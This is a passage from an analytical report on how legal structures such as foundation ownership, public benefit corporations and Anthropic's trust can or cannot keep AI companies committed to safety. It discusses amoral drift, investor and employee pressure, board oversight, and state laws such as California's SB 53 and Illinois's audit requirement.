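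An owner's long time horizon also protects outsiders only when harming them would eventually hurt the company. An owner who expects to hold a brewery for a century will worry about poisoning its customers, since lawsuits and a ruined brand would follow. The same reasoning applies to many AI accidents, but not to a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for it, or to harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

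Danish foundations have had decades to replace managers and correct mistakes, while AI developers may go through several generations of models in two years. Patience helps an owner withstand a bad quarter, but an AI company's overseers also have to understand a new danger and act on it within weeks.

The biggest difference between AI companies and foundation-owned firms in other industries is how much capital they need. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation-owned firms may struggle to raise outside capital, because they depend on their own profits and their owners do not want to dilute their stakes. A mature drug company or brewery can operate within that limit, but the OpenAI Foundation would have needed almost $32 billion in cash to keep its 26% stake through OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026.

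Special stock protects the OpenAI Foundation's power to choose directors, much as A shares protect the Novo Nordisk Foundation's votes, but it cannot make investors fund the next data centre. Novo Nordisk built its business largely from the profits on its medicines, so its foundation could overrule the board without first considering whether new investors would approve. An AI company that needs a large new investment every year or two has to consider whether investors would approve, even if its charter gives them no say.

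## Whether legal form can restrain an AI company

Long before AI companies tried it, economists and law professors were debating whether a company can keep a costly social purpose. The main reason for pessimism is a theory called amoral drift, which holds that companies abandon such commitments over time because control tends to pass to people who profit from dropping them.

### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) describe a simple model in which a company can either operate cleanly and earn $100, or earn $150 and do $60 of damage to other people. The clean choice is better for society because its net benefit is $100 rather than $90. A shareholder who minds a dollar of damage to strangers as much as losing 84 cents of company profit would vote for the clean choice.

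Suppose most shareholders feel that way, and then a bidder arrives who cares only about money.

1. The bidder offers $120 for the whole company, which is worth $100 under its clean management.
2. The bidder announces that if the offer succeeds, anyone who refused it will have to sell later at a price based on $110.
3. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome, so none feels responsible for it. Selling also pays better whether the bid succeeds or fails.
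4. The shareholders sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty method.

Nobody has a matching financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would pay $150 for a business that would then earn only $100.

Hart and Zingales acknowledged that this kind of takeover had become rare. Delaware's courts had made the low second price hard to impose, and poison pills in effect forced bidders to win a shareholder vote, where shareholders who cared about the damage could vote no. They thought the drift continued partly because directors wrongly believed they had to maximise the share price, a belief that public benefit corporation (PBC) law corrects. Buying the ordinary shares of Anthropic or OpenAI would also not give a hostile bidder control of either company's board.

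*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies protected themselves against shareholders when the bigger threat came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own valuable stock.

Even directors whom investors cannot remove may have to give in to employees and cloud providers who own stock. A young AI company cannot pay scarce researchers and cloud providers enough in cash, so it pays them partly in stock. Employees who receive only a salary tend to want a stable employer, because they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and gain little if it succeeds. Stock gives them a share of the gains and makes risk more attractive. Unlike most investors, employees and cloud providers can also bring the company to a halt by leaving or by withholding computing power.

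The chapter's main evidence is the reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. It also cites the rapid rise in the value of employees' stock. A sale of staff shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. It describes its explanation for the reversal as speculative.

This argument shows that employees have power, but it is less convincing about how they will use it. Some researchers who own stock would also threaten to leave over a reckless release. AI companies may also have less need to pay researchers in stock than before. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of almost $17 billion lets it pay more in cash, and now that its shares are listed, employees can eventually sell them and put their savings elsewhere. The argument is stronger for suppliers, because few companies can provide enough computing power to train a leading model, and an AI company cannot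 easily replace a supplier that wants faster growth.

### Tallarita's case for government control

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, had applied amoral drift to AI companies in the *Harvard Business Review* two weeks after Altman's return. Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, sets out his reasoning:

- A company's rules do not follow its employees when they leave. By offering to hire Altman and his team, Microsoft was in effect trying to buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders.
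- Founders could write a contract that ruled out profit-seeking completely, but investors would then prefer a rival with vaguer terms.
- Company law deals with unforeseen events by giving someone final control over the company's assets. This does not help if the asset is an AI system that nobody can control.

Tallarita concluded that governments should control dangerous AI as strictly as they control nuclear and biological hazards. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his view that inventive company structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

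Three years of fundraising have partly tested Tallarita's prediction about investors. Investors put $93.5 billion into Anthropic's offering even though they got almost no say in how the company is run. But OpenAI gave up its profit cap largely because investors demanded it. Investors seem willing to do without votes as long as their returns aren't limited and they expect the people in charge to pursue growth. This supports Tallarita's prediction more than the size of Anthropic's offering would suggest.

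His point about uncontrollable AI applies equally to governments, since a regulator could not switch off such a system either. It supports acting before a company trains or releases the model, which a well-informed board could also do. A better reason to rely on government is that the law would also cover other companies that investors might fund or staff might join.

Tallarita did not want companies to stop experimenting. According to Gatti, he thought keeping the profit motive was more promising than trying to suppress greed, and he advised AI companies to appoint directors with more varied views and reward them for putting in time and debating vigorously. Frazier (2026) interviewed him about Anthropic's prospectus in November 2026 for *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. They discussed its trustees, its share classes and what would make safety precautions last when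 they clash sharply with profit. By his 2023 reasoning, trustees without stock are only part of what would make those precautions last, because they cannot stop researchers from leaving or investors from backing someone else.

### Stopping alone

Suppose an AI company finds a dangerous ability in its new model and withholds it. If a rival is three months behind, customers may switch as soon as it releases a similar model. If that rival is less careful, the public still faces the same danger, and the company that stopped has lost revenue and influence it could have used for safety.

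Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether OpenAI and Anthropic would reconsider some of their models' restrictions as they face more competition from Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

In another of Hart and Zingales's models, price competition can reduce the profit that owners give up by behaving well. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at $6 each with a dirty method or at $8 each with a clean one. If the units sell for $10, choosing the clean method costs the owners $200 in profit. If competitors push the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, so the owners would have to close to avoid using the dirty one, but they would give up only $100 in profit. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, because they expect the winner to earn enormous profits.

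Hart and Zingales also considered a market with only two companies, in which a clean company could lose all its customers to a dirty one. They left open whether it is "acceptable to do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway".

The objection is weaker against a short delay. Three months may be enough to fix the fault, and a rival that hears about it may check its own model. The objection also assumes that the rival will not stop. If every developer assumes this about the others, they may all release models they would have preferred to hold back. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the safety policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found that several judge risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

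A law that applies to every developer would remove much of the problem. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's goals. What a company tells legislators may therefore matter as much as what it does with its own models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that passing Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, warned of the dangers of letting corporations undermine outside regulation of AI. Neither the balancing duty nor Anthropic's trust gives the public any say in the company's lobbying.

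### What part-time directors can know

Directors can stop a dangerous release only if they learn about the danger in time. Executives decide which tests staff run, how to describe the results and when to send them to the board. They also have reasons to want the launch, such as revenue and their own stock. They can weaken the board's oversight without breaking a rule or lying, for example by sending a long, optimistic report the evening before a meeting.

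Stelling and colleagues found few safeguards against this in the companies' published policies. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff independent of a project check whether it followed the rules. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive dedicated to managing risk. The scores cover only published policies, so some companies may do more in practice.

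Boards of banks and drug companies also depend on managers for information, but many have internal auditors who report directly to them. AI companies could copy this fairly cheaply. A policy that combined the best practices from each of the 12 companies would have scored 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis. Auditors could therefore tell directors that staff had skipped a test, but they would be less able to say whether the test would have detected the danger.

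Part-time directors can also refuse to decide until they have the information they need. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models by asking for more data. A rule that bars a model's release until the committee approves it gives executives a reason to answer such requests quickly.

### Protecting founders instead of the public

A rule that stops investors from removing directors also protects reckless or incompetent directors. Hart and Zingales thought that boards that choose their own successors suit charities, whose decisions are mostly about which causes to support. In a business, such a board can keep incompetent managers in place, which they considered so damaging that founders would often be unwise to create one.

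Fried and Reiter (2026) raise a similar objection to OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They write in the abstract, reprinted by LexBlog, that both companies raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They say that only Ben & Jerry's had tried this before, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this danger can explain why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors get rid of the trust. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's structure the better of the two.

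Ben & Jerry's is only one case, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, especially as its board shared power with a parent company that controlled the money. Danish foundations, which also answer to no owner, have a better record. A kill switch that lets investors override the trust gives the last word to the people the trust is supposed to restrain. It may protect investors from foolish trustees, but they would be most tempted to use it after the trustees had blocked something profitable.

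The entrenchment objection is more persuasive when it concerns founders. Taking votes from investors does not give any to the public, and protecting founders helps the public only if the founders are trustworthy or another body can remove them. Anthropic's trust can remove them through the directors it chooses, as long as those directors hold a majority of the board.

Hart and Zingales preferred to let shareholders vote on major policy questions. Many shareholders care about harm to others, and voting makes them feel responsible in a way that selling their shares does not. Shareholders could not judge each model release in time, but they could decide whether to require outside testing before every release. At Anthropic, however, the founders would probably decide such a vote by themselves.

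### What the forms can still do

These forms may be worth having even if they cannot force a company to be safe, because they give legal cover to directors who want to be careful. That cover is most useful when someone bids for the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run Twitter would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was far more than their advisers said the company was worth. The board of a PBC could have refused the same offer.

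These legal structures may also help a company attract people who care about safety. The trust's drafters wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could commit it to safety while still allowing profits for investors. Any company can promise to be careful, but founders who give a trust control of most board seats have given up power that a purely commercial founder would want to keep. Researchers who worry about AI may then prefer that company, and may object to a reckless decision after they join. This could partly offset the financial incentive created by their stock. The effect is hard to measure because Anthropic also pays very well. The same recruits also help it build more powerful models.

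A power that directors rarely use can still be valuable in an emergency. Suppose directors have a 1% chance each year of seeing clear evidence of a coming disaster while management wants to continue, and that they prevent the disaster half the time. Over ten years, the chance that their power prevents a disaster is about 5%, which would easily justify the legal fees and some lost sales. The benefit would shrink if the structure reassured legislators so much that they delayed safety laws.

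Regulators also gain some leverage, because OpenAI would have to ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements, while an ordinary company would not need their permission. Fried told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general could refuse, or demand stronger safeguards in return.

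### Proposed repairs

Several repairs would address particular weaknesses in these structures, and a few of them already exist in some form.

| Repair | Weakness it addresses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate boards | Directors supervise themselves | OpenAI must have two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board |
| Independent technical staff | Directors depend on management's reports | OpenAI must provide reasonable resources, with no minimum number of staff |
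| Published trust documents | Outsiders cannot tell who can overrule whom | Anthropic published its trust agreement for its share offering |
| Preset conditions for stopping | Executives decide under commercial pressure | California requires a published safety policy, but companies choose the conditions |
| A special share held for the public | Founders and investors can drop the mission by themselves | Company law allows it, but private bodies hold OpenAI's and Anthropic's special shares |
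| Standing for outsiders | Only investors can sue over the balancing duty | Delaware law does not allow it |
| Mandatory audits | Nobody independent has to check safety claims | Illinois has passed a law that requires them from 2028 |

Separate boards might leave OpenAI with less expertise. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies which found that some distance between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission. The research also found that these companies do well when those directors think of themselves as owners. A separate board would therefore need terms long enough to learn the business, and its own technical staff to explain the tests. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes that sense of ownership less likely.

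Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology in 2025, proposed amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. The requirement would cover companies whose founders would never create one voluntarily. But companies can choose which state to incorporate in, so a state that imposed this requirement might lose companies to one that didn't. The committee would also need its own sources of information.

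Publishing documents is the easiest fix on the list. Stock market rules already require some of this, but only for companies that sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's contract with its Foundation over the SSC's powers is still private. An attorney general could make publication a condition of agreeing to any future change.

Founders would find it much harder to write good conditions for stopping. Hart and Zingales doubted that a charter could specify the right decision years ahead, because nobody can describe every situation that might arise. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. A charter could instead bar the company from releasing any model with a listed ability until it is approved by an outside laboratory that has nothing to gain from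 the launch.

A special share held for the public could have stopped xAI from quietly dropping its benefit status, but it is hard to decide who should hold one. A federal agency would be a risky choice, because the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026 for keeping safety limits, and an agency under the same president could have used such a share to remove those limits. An independent body with a fixed purpose would be safer, as long as the company could not choose its members or cut off its funding.

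Giving outsiders standing would allow lawsuits that stockholders have no reason to bring. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that stockholders might sue trustees who harm Anthropic financially, but presumably not trustees who allow "unsafe but profitable strategies". Gatti's Jotwell review suggests letting certain groups affected by a company sue on its behalf, or appoint directors with vetoes over sensitive matters. Competitors could abuse a broad right to sue, so legislators might limit it to approved organisations seeking a court order rather than damages.

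Other proposals try to change what employees and investors want. A company could give its staff more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that was already drifting from its mission could set easy targets. Some dangers also take much longer than three years to appear, and few employees would wait ten years for the extra shares.

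Companies could also issue debt that converts into stock if they abandon their mission. The conversion would reduce the value of existing shares, but the penalty would have to be huge to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that few investors would accept the low returns on such debt.

State laws are starting to apply to large developers whatever their legal form. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The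 Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it ran tests or kept safeguards. They will be less useful where a company has promised little. For example, an auditor cannot fault a company for not pausing if its policy says only that it "may consider" a pause.
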